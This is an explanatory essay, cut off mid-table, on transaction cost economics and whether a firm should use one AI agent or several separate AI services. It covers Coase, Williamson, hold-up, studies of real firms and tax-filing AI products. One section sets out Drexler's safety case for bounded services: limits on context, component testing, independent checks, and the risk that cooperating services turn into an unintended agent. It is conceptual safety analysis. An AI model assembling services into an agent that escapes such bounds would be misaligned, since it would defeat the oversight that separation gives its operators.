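# Transaction costs and the choice between one AI agent and many AI services

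## The question: one AI agent or many separate services

Transaction cost economics explains why companies do some things themselves and buy others. Buying costs more than the price, because the buyer also has to find a supplier, specify the work, agree terms, check what arrives and do something about it if the work is bad. Economists call the cost of all this arranging the transaction cost. Ronald Coase began the theory in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), and Oliver Williamson later developed it into an account of which activities a firm should keep. The same choice now comes up with artificial intelligence. A company can give a whole piece of work to one AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its next step as it goes, or it can buy the parts from separate AI services, each of which does one limited task on request.

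### One tax filing, done two ways

Suppose a furniture maker has to file its yearly US corporate income tax return. Somebody must read the company's documents (ledgers, invoices, loan agreements, last year's return), research how the law treats anything unusual, calculate the tax, and check the result before an accountant signs the return.

Suppose one agent does all of this. The company bought a large industrial saw, and the invoice is dated 28 December, but an email from the workshop manager mentions that the installers only got the saw running on 9 January. US tax law ties the write-off to the year a company places a machine in service, so the deduction belongs in next year's return. An agent that has both the invoice and the email has a fair chance of catching this.

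Suppose the company buys four services instead. The document reader returns a table with the supplier, the amount and the invoice date. The research service correctly answers that the company may write off the saw. The calculation service does the arithmetic correctly but puts the deduction in the wrong year, because the table doesn't include the date the saw entered service. The checking service compares the return with the table and finds that they match. Every supplier has delivered what the company ordered, but the return is wrong. The company could have ordered a column for the date of entry into service, but somebody would have had to think of that beforehand, and next year's return will need a different column that nobody thought to order.

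The separate services also have advantages. The company can replace the research service without touching the rest, and only the document reader needs to see the payroll. The checking service starts without the preparer's assumptions. A specialised calculator may also be better at calculating, and researchers have measured this.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave language models all the information needed for 51 personal tax returns, so that only the calculation remained. The best model at the time got fewer than a third of them right. The models picked wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility. Those scores are now out of date, but newer models still get many returns wrong. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used returns from the same benchmark and found that OpenAI's GPT-6, the best general model in its comparison, got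 38% of returns entirely right unaided and 66% with web search.

They then had a model translate the tax forms and their official instructions into an ordinary computer program, with one function for each cell of the form. They ran the program on a separate set of worked returns, and the model rewrote any function whose cell came out wrong. GPT-6's first draft of the program got 95% of the test returns right, and the repaired version got 100%. The finished program runs without the model and was more accurate than the model doing the returns itself.

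These results are for personal returns and may not carry over to company filings, which are different and often messier. They also depend heavily on which model writes the program. The same procedure gave 85% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 0% with Qwen 3.6 8B, a small open model. The percentages also do not fit the stated 51 returns. The scores for the generated programs all move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with 40 returns, while those for the unaided models move in steps of 2, as they would with 50. The two sets of scores may therefore not cover the same cases. The gap between 66% and 100% is probably too wide for that to explain, but its exact size is doubtful.

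Software companies already sell both arrangements, and mixtures of them. *Byron Launches with AI Agents for Business Tax Preparation Workflows* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a platform for business returns whose agents turn raw client data into workpapers ready for review. Thomson Reuters sells a "Gather Agent" that collects and verifies documents and passes the data to a separate "Tax Preparer Agent". Wolters Kluwer (2026) sells tax research as a separate tool. Most of these descriptions come from the vendors, so they are good evidence that the products exist but not that they work well.

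### Coase's question, asked of AI

Economists in Coase's day described an economy coordinated by prices. When something is scarce in one place, its price rises there and resources move towards it. Coase pointed out that this doesn't describe the inside of a company, where a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to. If prices coordinate production so well, Coase asked, "why is there any organisation?" Everybody could work as a freelancer and strike a new bargain for each job. His answer was that using a market costs something, and firms exist where giving orders costs less. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* compares firms to islands in a sea of contracts and raises the opposite question of why there are so many small islands instead of a few large continents.

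AI raises a similar pair of questions. If good AI services are for sale and one program can call another in seconds, why build a single agent that does everything? And if a single agent is convenient, why does it not take over the work of every other tool?

The best-known case for separate services came from work on AI safety. Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence could belong to a pool of services, rather than to the single self-improving agent pursuing goals in the world that most writers on very advanced AI had pictured. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and some services develop new ones. When no existing service meets a need, the development services build one that does. The pool as a whole can then do anything a general agent could, though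 no single service can, and no service needs aims beyond its current task. Drexler thought buyers would therefore have little reason to want the general agent, a claim that other writers dispute.

The safety argument for separate services is that engineers can test each component by itself before putting it into a larger system, and can limit what information it receives, what it keeps from one job to the next and how much computing power it gets. They can also have independent services criticise one another's proposals. The tax program is a small example of why boundaries help. Every cell had its own function, so a wrong number was easy to trace to the code that produced it. When a single agent works through a whole return and gets the total wrong, the mistake could be anywhere in a long chain of steps.

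Drexler wrote that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it, and that people could deliberately use the services to build a dangerous agent. But he also claimed that the safer design was the natural and efficient one, so developers could adopt it without giving anything up. If one unified agent turns out to be cheaper or better for most work, keeping services separate would mean giving up money or performance for safety, which companies in a race are unlikely to do.

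### Weights, tokens and context

Most current agents run on a large language model, and a few facts about such models decide what "bundling" can mean.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what it produces for a given input. To train a model, developers start with random weights and feed in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Training is expensive and happens before customers use the model. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, so the model does not learn from preparing a customer's tax return.

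Because the weights are a file, anyone who holds the file can copy it. Drexler emphasized that, unlike living things, AI systems can be reproduced by downloading files and can pass on knowledge by copying their parameters (another word for weights). An accounting firm can't copy a brilliant tax specialist, but a firm with good weights can run a thousand copies of them at once if it can pay for the computers.

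Models handle text in small pieces called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, a rare word may be several, and a page of English is several hundred. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one time, and it has to hold the user's instructions, any documents, the results of earlier steps and the model's own output so far. The model can therefore draw only on what training left in its weights and what is in its context at that moment. General tax rules may be in the weights, but the email about the saw can only be in the context, and if nobody puts it there, even a very capable model can't use it.

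An agent is such a model running in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or searching a legal database. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again.

Providers generally charge by the token. In the tax example, if the furniture maker's ledger is 100,000 tokens long and four separate services each read it, the company pays for 400,000 tokens of reading alone. A single agent loads the ledger once, but the company usually pays again for everything in the agent's context, often at a discount, each time the agent takes another step. Either design can be cheaper, depending on how much the services need to read and how many steps the agent takes.

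### Three meanings of "one agent"

Capabilities can be integrated in three separate ways. Integration in weights means that one trained model has them all, so the same model can read an invoice and interpret a statute. Integration in context means that one running process has all the information, such as both the invoice and the email. Integration in ownership means that one company controls the parts, so a manager can order a change that an outside customer would have to negotiate.

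These often don't coincide. The furniture maker's taxes could be filed in any of the following ways, and people might call almost any of them "an AI agent that does your taxes".

| Arrangement | Models (weights) | Contexts | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent uses only its owner's software | One | One | One |
| One company runs four copies of a model, one for each part of the job | One | Four | One |
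| One agent operates tax software that other companies own | One | One | Several |
| Four suppliers each sell a service, and all rent the same model | One | Four | Several |
| Four suppliers each sell a service and train their own model | Four | Four | Four |

The third arrangement closely resembles a product on the market. *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*, in Accounting Today, describes a demonstration in which an agent opened ProConnect, another company's tax program, and worked through its menus and fields until it had a complete return. The agent then passes the return to a second agent that reconciles it with the source documents, so the checking still happens in a separate context.

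One company can also own several services while the work stays divided among them. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts figures from clients' documents and passes them to a separate tax engine, after which accountants correct and approve the return. Thrive Holdings, which built the system with OpenAI, also owns and operates the accounting business that uses it. Its engineers could therefore see every correction an accountant made and use it in development, whereas an outside vendor would have had to bargain for access to that data. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields right, and six weeks later 86% did. These are the companies' own figures for individual and trust returns, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from common ownership.

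In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written four years after his report, Drexler said he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. He still thought that describing AI as separate services fitted. That position is reasonable if "separate" refers to tasks and contexts, but much harder to defend if it refers to weights. He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had supposed.

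Most of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up the three meanings. Evidence that one model trained on many tasks beats several narrow models doesn't show that one agent should run the whole job, or that one company will end up owning the industry, since a thousand firms can rent the same model and run it in separate contexts. People make the reverse mistake just as often when they conclude that models will become specialised because AI makes it cheaper to find and pay suppliers. Cheaper contracting affects who owns what, but a supplier can do specialised work with a general model.

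The safety benefits of using separate services depend on different kinds of separation. Limiting what a service can see depends on its context, while being able to dismiss a bad supplier depends on ownership. An independent check depends largely on weights. If the checking service is another copy of the model that prepared the tax return, it may misread the statute in the same way, even if its context is clean. Drexler recognized this and argued that independent checks need real diversity among the systems.

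### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence covers all three meanings. Economic theory identifies the costs to look for and predicts when a firm should make something rather than buy it. But the theory was developed for people, who have limited foresight and may cheat, and it mostly concerns ownership. Field studies can show whether real companies behave as the theory predicts, but because those companies are run by humans, the studies leave open whether the theory applies to software. Arguments about AI are attempts to apply it to software, and they are useful mainly for showing which assumptions their conclusions depend on.

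Experiments on neural networks provide evidence about weights. They can show whether training on one task helps or harms performance on another, and whether parts trained together still work when paired with other parts. Comparisons that give the same job to one agent and to several provide evidence mostly about context, and a new model can change the result within months. In simulated markets, researchers let AI agents buy and sell, and can observe what arranging a deal costs and whether the agents cheat, but these markets lack real courts and reputations. The conduct of AI companies involves real money and contracts, but a company may buy a supplier to save on transaction costs or to shut out a rival, and the two can look the same from outside.

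## Why firms exist: Coase, Williamson and incomplete contracts

### What it costs to use a market

Coase wrote that the costs of using a market include finding out the relevant prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange. Specialists who sell price information can reduce the first cost but not eliminate it. A furniture maker that ran its workshop through separate contracts would have to negotiate with a sawyer over cutting the planks and with a joiner over assembling the chairs, and the sawyer and joiner would have to agree with each other on when the planks arrive.

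Employment replaces these bargains with one. The joiner accepts a wage and agrees to follow the furniture maker's directions within limits. The contract sets only those limits, and the furniture maker decides the details later. Coase thought this mattered most when a buyer needs a service over a long period and can't predict the details. In January the furniture maker doesn't know whether it will want chairs or tables in June. The joiner may not much care which he makes, but the furniture maker cares a great deal, so it pays for the right to decide then.

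Coase argues that one big firm doesn't carry out all production because directing work inside a firm also has costs, and the cost of managing each extra activity rises as the firm grows. Managers make more mistakes about where people and machines would be most useful, especially when the activities are dissimilar, far apart, or subject to changing prices. A large firm may also have to pay some people more, because they would rather run their own small business than a department of a larger one.

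A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Suppose it costs the furniture maker 10 to arrange any service with an outsider. Doing its own bookkeeping would cost 4 in management time, and doing its own deliveries would cost 7. By then the managers are stretched, and running an advertising department would cost 12. So the company does its own bookkeeping and deliveries but hires an advertising agency.

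This reasoning also applies to new technology, but it doesn't by itself predict whether firms will grow or shrink. Coase wrote that the telephone would tend to make firms larger because it lets managers supervise distant work. In a footnote, he added that most inventions lower the costs of both managing and contracting. If the telephone lowers the cost of contracting more than the cost of managing, firms shrink.

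Coase offered no independent way to measure either cost, which made his explanation hard to test. If the furniture maker makes its own screws, an economist can say that buying them must have been expensive to arrange, and if it buys them, that managing a screw department must have been expensive, so the explanation fits either outcome. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz complained that the proposition was hard to disagree with or to refute. Tadelis and Williamson (2011) argue in *Theories of Firm and Market Organization* that Coase's focus on employment didn't help either. A large company has its own lawyers and also hires law firms, and in both cases employees do the legal work, so the existence of employees can't explain which work stays in the company. To make predictions, economists needed features of a transaction that they could observe beforehand.

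### Two assumptions about people

The fullest attempt to name those features is Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, which starts from two assumptions about people.

Bounded rationality, an idea Williamson took from the social scientist Herbert Simon, means that people try to act sensibly but can foresee, calculate and communicate only so much. The furniture maker and its suppliers therefore can't write a contract that covers every circumstance, and any contract for something complicated will be incomplete.

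Opportunism means seeking one's own interest with guile. It includes lying and stealing, but Williamson thought it more often took subtler forms, such as withholding or disguising information. A supplier might exaggerate its experience before signing a contract, and afterwards blame a late delivery on the weather. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson wrote that most people do what they say most of the time. Trouble arises in the exceptions, when something unforeseen happens and a lot of money depends on how the parties respond. His argument requires only that some people cheat and that their partners can't reliably identify them in advance, though critics think even this gives guile too much weight.

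The theory depends on both assumptions. If people could foresee everything, they would write a complete contract at the start, leaving no gaps to exploit. If people were entirely honest, gaps wouldn't matter much, because one general clause could commit each side to disclose whatever it knows, do whatever is best for the two together, and divide the gain in a fixed ratio. Two companies certain to honour that clause could work together as smoothly as two departments. Williamson noted that robots come close to this case because they obey at no cost, though only within a limited range of responses.

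### What makes one purchase riskier than another

Asset specificity is the most important of the features Williamson named. An asset is specific to a relationship if it would lose value outside it. This differs from the accounting distinction between fixed and variable costs. A delivery lorry is a fixed cost, but many other companies would buy it. Teaching a worker procedures unique to one company is recorded as a running expense, yet no other employer would pay for that knowledge.

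Williamson distinguished at least four kinds of asset specificity. A supplier may build its plant next door to one customer (site specificity), or make a mould that produces only that customer's part (physical specificity). Its workers may learn skills that are useful only in this job (human specificity). It may also add capacity that it needs only because of one large buyer (dedicated assets).

Uncertainty matters mostly in combination with specificity. If the furniture maker uses standard screws and changes its designs, it can buy different screws, perhaps from another supplier. But if a supplier has built a special tool for it, the furniture maker needs that supplier's consent to each change, and the supplier would be expensive to replace. The more often plans change, the more often the two must renegotiate.

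Frequency matters because special arrangements cost money to set up. A company won't create a department, or even an arbitration procedure, for something it buys once in ten years. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson listed complexity instead of frequency, because contracts have more gaps when more features of the transaction have to fit together.

Specific investment also reduces the competition a buyer can rely on. Suppose ten metalworking shops bid for a contract to make parts for the furniture maker. If the job needs nothing special, the winner keeps the work only as long as it matches the other nine. But if the winner builds a special tool and learns the quirks of the job, the other nine can no longer compete on equal terms when the contract comes up for renewal, and the tool is worth less to any other customer. Williamson called this shift from many bidders to one supplier facing one buyer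 the fundamental transformation. It can happen without special tools, because learning on the job can have the same effect.

### A hold-up, worked through

Say the furniture maker wants to make a chair with an unusual metal joint. A metalworking shop can make the joints, which are worth 150 to the furniture maker, if it first builds a tool that costs 100. No other customer wants the joints, but the shop could use the tool to make something else worth 40. If the tool costs nothing to run, building it to make the joints would create a surplus of 50.

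The two agree on a price of 120, which would leave the shop 20 ahead and the furniture maker 30 ahead. After the shop builds the tool, the furniture maker asks for a new price, saying that the finish isn't what it had in mind or that chairs are selling badly. The contract doesn't settle the matter, and going to court would be slow and expensive.

The shop has already spent the 100 and can't get it back, so it compares any new offer with the 40 it could earn elsewhere. The furniture maker gets nothing without a deal. If the two do business, they have 150 to share, which is 110 more than they would get separately. An equal split of that gain gives each side 55, so the shop receives 40 + 55 = 95. It paid 100, so it has lost 5, and the furniture maker has gained 55. A shop that expects this doesn't build the tool, and the surplus of 50 is never created.

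Economists call this hold-up. It can happen without anyone breaking the law, and the buyer also loses, because it never gets its joints.

Whether the shop builds the tool depends on how much the tool's output is worth elsewhere. If that value is v, an equal split gives the shop v + (150 − v)/2, or (150 + v)/2, which reaches the break-even point of 100 when v is 50. The shop would therefore build the tool if v were 60, even with the same unscrupulous customer, but not if v were 40. The result also depends on the assumption of an equal split. With v at 40, the shop breaks even if it can extract 60 of the 110 at stake, about 55%, so a slightly tougher negotiator would go ahead.

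There are several ways around the problem, but they have drawbacks. The furniture maker could pay 30 in advance, and after the equal split each side would come out 25 ahead. But once paid, the shop might build a cheaper tool and argue that it meets the description. The shop could instead buy a general-purpose tool, also for 100, and make a plainer joint worth 115 to any customer. That is safe, but it creates a surplus of 15 instead of 50. Williamson expected that when parties can't make their promises credible, some would switch to general-purpose investments, some would bring the activity inside the firm, and some deals would never happen.

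Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian worked out in 1978 how much a partner can take. At the agreed price of 120, the tool earns 80 more than it would in its next-best use. This 80 is the quasi-rent, and the furniture maker can demand nearly all of it before the shop would do better to walk away. The shop's profit is only 20, because it needs 100 of the 120 to recover the cost of the tool, so a supplier making a modest profit in a competitive industry can still have a great deal to lose. The amount at risk is smaller when another customer would pay nearly as much. If a rival chair maker would pay 110 for the same joints, only 10 is at risk, however specialized the tool looks. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that as the amount at risk grows, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of common ownership.

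### Markets, firms and the arrangements in between

Buying the joints on the market and making them in-house are the two extremes. Williamson (1991), in *Comparative Economic Organization*, added the hybrid and treated market, hybrid and hierarchy (his term for the firm) as distinct forms that differ in their means of coordination and control and in their ability to adapt. A hybrid is typically a long-term contract between companies that stay independent but protect each other with extra safeguards. These might include opening the books to an auditor, agreeing on an arbitrator, or giving a "hostage", something of value that a party forfeits if it walks away. Williamson gave the example of a 32-year agreement to supply coal to the Nevada Power Company.

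| | Market | Hybrid | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saving money | Each side keeps what it saves | In between | Weak, as with a salary |
| Response when circumstances change | Each side decides for itself | The two negotiate within agreed rules | A common boss decides |
| Disputes | Courts apply the contract | Mostly private settlement, with courts as a last resort | Management decides |

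The last row reflects a legal difference. A court will hear a company's complaint about a supplier's late delivery, but not one division's complaint about another division's late delivery. Williamson thought this made a manager's decisions final, because the losing division has nowhere else to appeal.

When asset specificity is zero, the market is the cheapest form, because both sides have a strong reason to keep costs down and either can leave if the other behaves badly. A firm weakens that incentive and adds administrative costs, so it starts out more expensive. As specificity rises, leaving gets harder, and two parties that need each other must negotiate every change of plan. The cost of using the market therefore rises steeply, while the firm's cost rises more slowly because a manager can decide what to do. The hybrid's cost starts between the two and rises at an intermediate rate.

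As an invented example of how the choice changes, suppose that arranging a transaction costs 2 + 6k on the market, 5 + 3k under a hybrid and 11 + k inside a firm, where k is the degree of specificity.

| Specificity (k) | Market | Hybrid | Firm | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | Market |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | 13 | Hybrid |
| 4 | 26 | 17 | 15 | Firm |

The market is cheapest when k is below 1, the hybrid when k is between 1 and 3, and the firm when k is above 3. This improves on Coase because an outsider can often judge how specialised a tool or skill is without first knowing who ended up owning it, so the prediction can be tested and could turn out to be wrong.

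Production costs matter as well as the cost of arranging the work. An outside shop with fifty customers may run its presses all day, while a furniture maker with its own press uses it one day a week. Williamson counted this idle time against making things in-house, but not as a basic limit on firms, since a company could buy the shop and keep serving the other customers. He conceded that those customers might not want to order from a supplier that a competitor owned.

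Williamson used Boeing's 787 as a case in his Nobel lecture. Boeing outsourced the highly specialised fuselage to Vought Aircraft Industries, the programme ran into long delays, and in 2009 Boeing took over the fuselage plant. Williamson argued that anybody applying his theory would have kept the fuselage in-house. But he was writing after the fact, and one aircraft is weak evidence. He also admitted that part of the trouble came from the work of many suppliers failing to fit together at once, and that his theory, which takes transactions one at a time, had no worked-out treatment of that problem.

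### Who should own the tool

If the furniture maker bought the tool itself, it would pay 100, hire somebody to run it and get joints worth 150, with no hold-up. But common ownership isn't a complete cure, as Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained in 1986. Hart and John Moore extended the argument in 1990.

Grossman and Hart defined ownership as residual control, the right to decide any use of an asset that the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore determines what each side can do if negotiations fail, since the owner can leave with the asset. That affects how much each side will invest beforehand.

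More invented numbers for the tool example can show this. Suppose the metalworker could spend effort worth 8 learning to get more out of the tool, which would raise the value of the joints by 12. The furniture maker could spend 16 redesigning the chair around the joint, which would add 24. No contract can require either investment, because a court couldn't tell whether anyone had made it. Each side alone holds the knowledge it gains. Without the partner, the learning would be worth 8 to a metalworker who had the tool, and the redesign would be worth 16 to a furniture maker who had it. Without the tool, both would be worth nothing.

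After the investments, the two bargain and split the gain equally, as before. Each side receives half of what its investment adds to their joint output, plus half of what it adds to its own fallback position. If the metalworker owns the tool, it gets half of 12 plus half of 8 from learning, or 10, which covers the learning cost of 8. If the furniture maker owns the tool, the metalworker can't use the learning outside the relationship and gets only 6, which is less than the cost.

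| Who controls the tool | Metalworker's return on learning (cost 8) | Furniture maker's return on redesign (cost 16) | Result | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metalworker | 10 | 12 | Only the metalworker invests | 4 |
| Furniture maker | 6 | 20 | Only the furniture maker invests | 8 |
| Both, each with a veto | 6 | 12 | Neither invests | 0 |

If both invested, the gain would be 12, but no form of ownership leads both to do so. Transferring the tool to the furniture maker strengthens its reason to invest and weakens the metalworker's. In this example the furniture maker should own the tool, because its investment matters more. If the metalworker's learning were more valuable, the metalworker should keep it. In this theory, it therefore always matters which firm buys the other.

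The prediction in the third row of the table, that joint ownership is never the best arrangement, is the theory's easiest to challenge. The economist Bengt Holmström objected that joint ventures have always been common. He added that the theory is very hard to test because it depends on investments that nobody can observe or price, and that its models contain individuals who own things but no firms. Tadelis and Williamson, who report these objections, were defending a rival theory. Holmström also credited Grossman, Hart and Moore, though, with improving economists' understanding of how market incentives work. Tadelis and Williamson themselves objected that one entrepreneur could own both stages and coordinate a manager in charge of each, with neither manager owning the other's tools.

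The two theories also differ on when the loss occurs. For Grossman and Hart, bargaining goes smoothly, and the loss comes from investments that people didn't make because they expected to bargain. For Williamson, much of the loss comes later, from haggling and delay after circumstances have changed. A boss who can settle disputes is therefore valuable in his theory but has little role in theirs.

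### Why there is not one giant firm

Grossman and Hart argue that firms don't keep merging into one giant firm because each acquisition weakens somebody's incentives. Williamson approached the limits of firm size through a puzzle.

Suppose the furniture maker buys the whole metalworking shop, tells its owner to carry on as before, and intervenes only when doing so brings a net gain. Williamson called this policy selective intervention. The combined company should never do worse than the two separate businesses did, and should sometimes do better. The furniture maker could then make the same arrangement with the timber yard, the haulage company and its main competitor, and so on until one company owned everything. No such company exists, so something must prevent this.

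Coase's argument that managers become overstretched doesn't solve the puzzle, because head office can leave decisions with the people who were already making them. Williamson's earlier explanation, that large firms lose information as it passes up and down many layers of management, fails for the same reason. He made that argument in 1967. The psychologist F. C. Bartlett had shown how badly messages can be distorted when people pass them along. Eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, each copying the previous drawing, and the final one was recognisably a cat. But under selective intervention, most information would never have to pass through the layers.

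Williamson later answered that the policy rests on promises nobody can enforce. Head office promises to let the shop keep its own profits, to interfere only when doing so brings a gain, and to give the shop its share of any gain. The shop's former owner, now its manager, promises to look after machines that are no longer his. Williamson thought these promises would hold only if both sides and an impartial arbiter all knew the same facts and the arbiter cost nothing.

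After the merger, the manager has less reason to keep his promise. When he owned the presses, he paid for overhauls because a worn-out press was his loss. Now an overhaul reduces his division's profits this year, while the company bears the loss from wear. He therefore runs the presses hard and puts off maintenance. Head office can send inspectors, but they are an added cost of the merger because nobody needed them before.

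Head office's promises are no more reliable. It now controls the accounts, including the price the chair division pays for joints and the amount the metal division must set aside for depreciation, so it can reduce the manager's profits without openly breaking its word. As an independent supplier, he could have refused a bad price and taken his tools elsewhere, but he has sold the tools. Even if head office behaves honestly, he can't easily confirm it.

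Both sides may therefore prefer a salary and some supervision. A salaried manager has little reason to wear out the presses and little to fear from how the company keeps its accounts, but he also has less reason to find savings. If an independent shop discovers a cheaper way to make a joint, it keeps the money until its rivals catch up. Inside a company, the chair division will say it suggested the idea and ask for a share, and refusing would look unfair. Companies do reward ideas, but modestly. Williamson cited a 1984 newspaper report in which Eastman Kodak said it had paid $3.6 million for employees' suggestions that it believed would save $16 million. In his account, firms use weak incentives because strong ones cause trouble inside them, and a company can't fix weak incentives just by paying division managers like entrepreneurs.

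Williamson saw a gap in this argument. Many suppliers are already owned by scattered shareholders and run by salaried managers, so they lack an owner's incentives even before a merger. Buying one seems to improve coordination without weakening incentives, and the argument doesn't explain why a firm shouldn't do it. Williamson replied that a merger still changes salaried managers' incentives. Promotion in the larger company depends more on getting on well with other divisions and less on bargaining hard for one's own. Shareholders see only the whole company's results, so poor work in one division is easier to miss. The accounts are also likely to favour the division that did the buying.

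He called these effects more speculative than the ones for owner-managers, and probably weaker. His explanation therefore works best when a company buys a supplier from the person who runs it. For a merger between two large corporations, he relied more on the general costs of bureaucracy, in particular the greater opportunity for internal politics in a bigger organisation.

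## What studies of real firms found

To test Williamson's theory, an economist needs a list of things a company could make or buy, a record of which it chose for each, and a measure of specificity that doesn't depend on that record. Companies don't publish such lists, so in the early 1980s economists began compiling them, often by asking engineers and purchasing managers.

### Car parts and aerospace parts

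Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, examined 133 components used by General Motors and Ford. Vertical integration means one company owns successive stages of production, such as a parts plant and an assembly line. They counted a component as made in-house if the company produced at least 80% of its own supply. They measured specialised know-how indirectly, using an engineer's rating of the effort that went into developing each component.

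GM and Ford were significantly more likely to make a component themselves if it had a high rating, and also if only one company used it. (A significant result is one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.) According to the part of the study's conclusion reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), a supplier that helps to develop a part before production starts learns how to make it, and the carmaker would have to pay for another supplier to learn the same things. The carmaker can't own what the supplier's engineers know the way it can own a mould that it lends to the supplier.

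Scott Masten's *The Organization of Production* (1984) covered nearly 1,900 components of a large aerospace system. The company's staff classified each component by whether it was specialised to the company and whether it was complex. Masten estimated how likely the company was to make each kind of component itself.

| | Simple component | Complex component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Under 1% | 2% |
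| Specialised | 31% | 92% |

Williamson's theory predicts this pattern, because specificity and gaps in the contract do the most harm when they occur together. Masten's table is probably the clearest result in this literature, but it describes one company's programme, and that company's employees classified the parts.

### Coal contracts

Most American electric utilities buy their coal, and economists have studied how long they commit to a supplier. A power plant built beside a mine can get its coal without a railway, but it loses much of that advantage if it has to buy from another mine. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, analysed 277 contracts between coal suppliers and utilities. His measures of relationship-specific investment included whether the plant stood beside the mine and how much coal the contract covered each year. Where those investments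 mattered more, the parties signed longer contracts and relied less on repeated bargaining.

Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, studied 89 Wyoming coal contracts from 1972 to 1984. Contracts were longer when the mine had invested in reserves and when the utility had built generating units for that type of coal. But dedicated capacity was associated with shorter contracts, the opposite of what transaction cost theory predicts. Parties that had traded before also signed shorter contracts, perhaps because experience with a partner replaces some of the protection a long contract gives.

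All these comparisons share a weakness, because firms don't choose their investments at random. A utility that already expects to buy from one mine for thirty years is more likely to build a plant next to it, so the long commitment may explain the investment. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, tried to get around this with the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, which made some coal-buying relationships less specific for reasons unrelated to the contracts. He used a difference-in-difference comparison, which compares the change among buyers affected by the law with the change among other buyers over the same period. His results broadly supported the theory. This is better evidence than a snapshot of contracts, though it assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law.

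Long contracts may also be a form of insurance. *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants* describes work by the economist Akshaya Jha, who found that plants facing more uncertain coal prices signed longer contracts and paid more for contract coal. A 10% rise in price uncertainty was associated with a 0.9% rise in the contract price. He estimated that buying all coal on the spot market (for immediate delivery at the current price) would save the plants $2.9 billion a year on average. Jha concluded that both risk aversion and specific investment shape the contracts, so an analysis that leaves out risk could overstate the role of specific investment.

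### General Motors and Fisher Body

The best-known case in this literature is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, a maker of closed car bodies. In 1919, when most cars were still open, GM bought 60% of Fisher and signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed bodies from the company at cost plus 17.6%. *Contracting on time*, which draws on Coase's later research, gives some of the other terms. The Fisher brothers received a share of the profits and half the voting rights for five years. The four younger brothers had guaranteed jobs for five years, and the two elder ones had seven-year contracts that they could leave after five. GM bought the remaining 40% in 1926.

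In 1978 Klein, Crawford and Alchian presented GM's dealings with Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, as a hold-up. They argued that the exclusive contract protected Fisher, because GM could otherwise have demanded a lower price after Fisher had invested in equipment for GM's bodies. But the contract left GM exposed when demand for closed bodies grew much faster than expected. The price formula added 17.6% to Fisher's costs but didn't count interest on capital as a cost. If a new machine saved $10 of labour on each body, Fisher's markup would fall by $1.76, and Fisher would also have to finance the machine. According to Klein and his colleagues, Fisher used too much labour and too little machinery, and refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly plants, until GM ended the problem by buying the company. Much of their evidence was testimony that Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time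 of the merger, gave in an antitrust case about 25 years later.

In 2000 the *Journal of Law and Economics* published several papers that re-examined the records. Coase found that Fisher had in fact built plants near GM's, and found no sign that it had deliberately used inefficient methods. He also pointed to A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that supplied GM with car frames for decades from a plant that had few other uses. GM was a very large customer, yet the two companies relied on contracts and never merged.

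Robert Freeland argued that GM wanted to keep the Fisher brothers themselves, whose skill in running body plants was hard to replace. On the terms above, all six brothers could have left by 1924, while the supply contract ran until 1929. Freeland thought the merger made GM more vulnerable, because it came to depend on the brothers as managers and they could use that to ask for more. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued that GM merged to coordinate production and inventories, secure a supply of bodies, and gain the brothers' talents as executives. They described the relationship before 1926 as one of trust.

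Klein answered that the contract had worked until demand outgrew what the parties had planned. He argued that the hold-up came later, over Fisher's reluctance to pay for a new body plant in Flint, Michigan, near GM's Buick factory. Coase rejected this version too. The 1978 account of badly placed plants and deliberate inefficiency now looks weak, but economists still disagree about whether GM faced a narrower hold-up shortly before the merger.

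The two sides mostly agree on the dates, the price formula and the share purchases, but disagree about why GM bought Fisher. Any of the proposed motives would explain the purchase, so historians had to look at facts on which the explanations differ, such as where Fisher had built its plants and how GM treated suppliers it never bought. Even good records can leave the question open, since a threat by the brothers to resign would fit Freeland's account but would also be a kind of hold-up. An economist who knows only that a company bought its supplier can't infer that the supplier had been exploiting it. Few mergers have been studied this closely, so most claims about motives in the literature rest on much thinner evidence.

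### The review of the evidence

Lafontaine and Slade's *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007) reviewed 25 years of statistical studies. The table counts the results they list, most of which are about whether companies make something or buy it from a supplier.

| Feature of the transaction | Studies | Link with in-house production |
|---|---|---|
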